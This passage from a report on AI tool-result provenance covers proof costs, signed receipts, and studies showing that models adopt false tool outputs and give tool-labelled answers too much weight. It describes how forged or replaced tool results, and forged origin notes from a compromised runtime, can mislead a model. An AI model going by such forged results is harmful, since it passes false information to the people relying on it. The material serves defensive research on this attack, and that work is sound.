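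Proving has become faster since then. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for recent systems. At those rates, proving a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes. The two systems that were compared directly with running the model without a proof were about 10 to 1,000 times slower. *Sable* (2026) describes a method that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of that gain comes from a faster graphics processor. The method doesn't yet hide private data.

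These proofs may become practical for short answers where a mistake would have serious consequences. A signed receipt takes far less computation and is more relevant for showing that an email search returned three messages.

### Telling the model that the origin is confirmed

A receipt could also help the model decide whether to use a result. But in practice, the model would rely on the runtime to check the signature and add a note that the origin was confirmed, and a runtime that can forge a result can also forge that note.

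Even an accurate note confirming where a result came from should usually change the model's judgement very little. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, and someone replaces 2% of its results with false ones. Without a receipt, a result has a 93.1% chance of being true (0.98 × 0.95). Confirming its origin raises this only to 95%. If half the results were replaced, confirmation would raise the chance from 47.5% to 95%.

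In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested a related kind of note. Claude Opus 5 had to give an item's colour code or abstain, and the code came from a record that was sometimes false. In one condition, the record had ten extra fields, including a content hash and a status of "unchecked". In an earlier run, the model could instead call a reliable tool to check the code.

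| Condition | Used a false code | Used a correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Extra fields, marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |
| Reliable checking tool available | 0 of 96 | 48 of 48 |

The extra fields didn't reduce the use of false codes, and they made the model use fewer correct ones. The checking tool worked because it supplied the right answer, although that run also used different instructions. The samples were small, and when Bronder repeated the plain condition four days later, the model used only 7 of 24 false codes. The model also had no information that could have shown which codes were false.

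Confirming that a result came from a tool could, like a source mark, make models accept it too readily. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models wrong answers that appeared to come from either a tool or a user. All nine adopted more of the wrong answers when they appeared to come from a tool. The models also adopted more when the user wrote "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", although nobody had verified that a calculator was involved.

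The researchers also measured how much weight the models gave to their own earlier preference between two answers. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1. The weights were between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user supplied the wrong answer, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when a tool did. A note confirming that a result came from a calculator could lower the weight further, even when the calculator was wrong.

Neither study compared confirmed results with unconfirmed ones, so the effect of a genuine receipt on a model's judgement remains untested. An experiment could measure it by giving models true and false results, with the origin of each marked as confirmed, marked as unconfirmed or left unmarked. The marking would help if models rejected more forged results without accepting more false results from genuine tools.

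The runtime can act on a receipt without involving the model. In a small pilot, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) compared labelling unreliable material with withholding it. A model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly with clean input. Adding five contradictory summaries lowered the score to 32, even though labels identified their source. When the software withheld the summaries, the score stayed at 45. A runtime could withhold any tool result whose signature is missing or invalid, but a false result with a valid signature would still reach the model.
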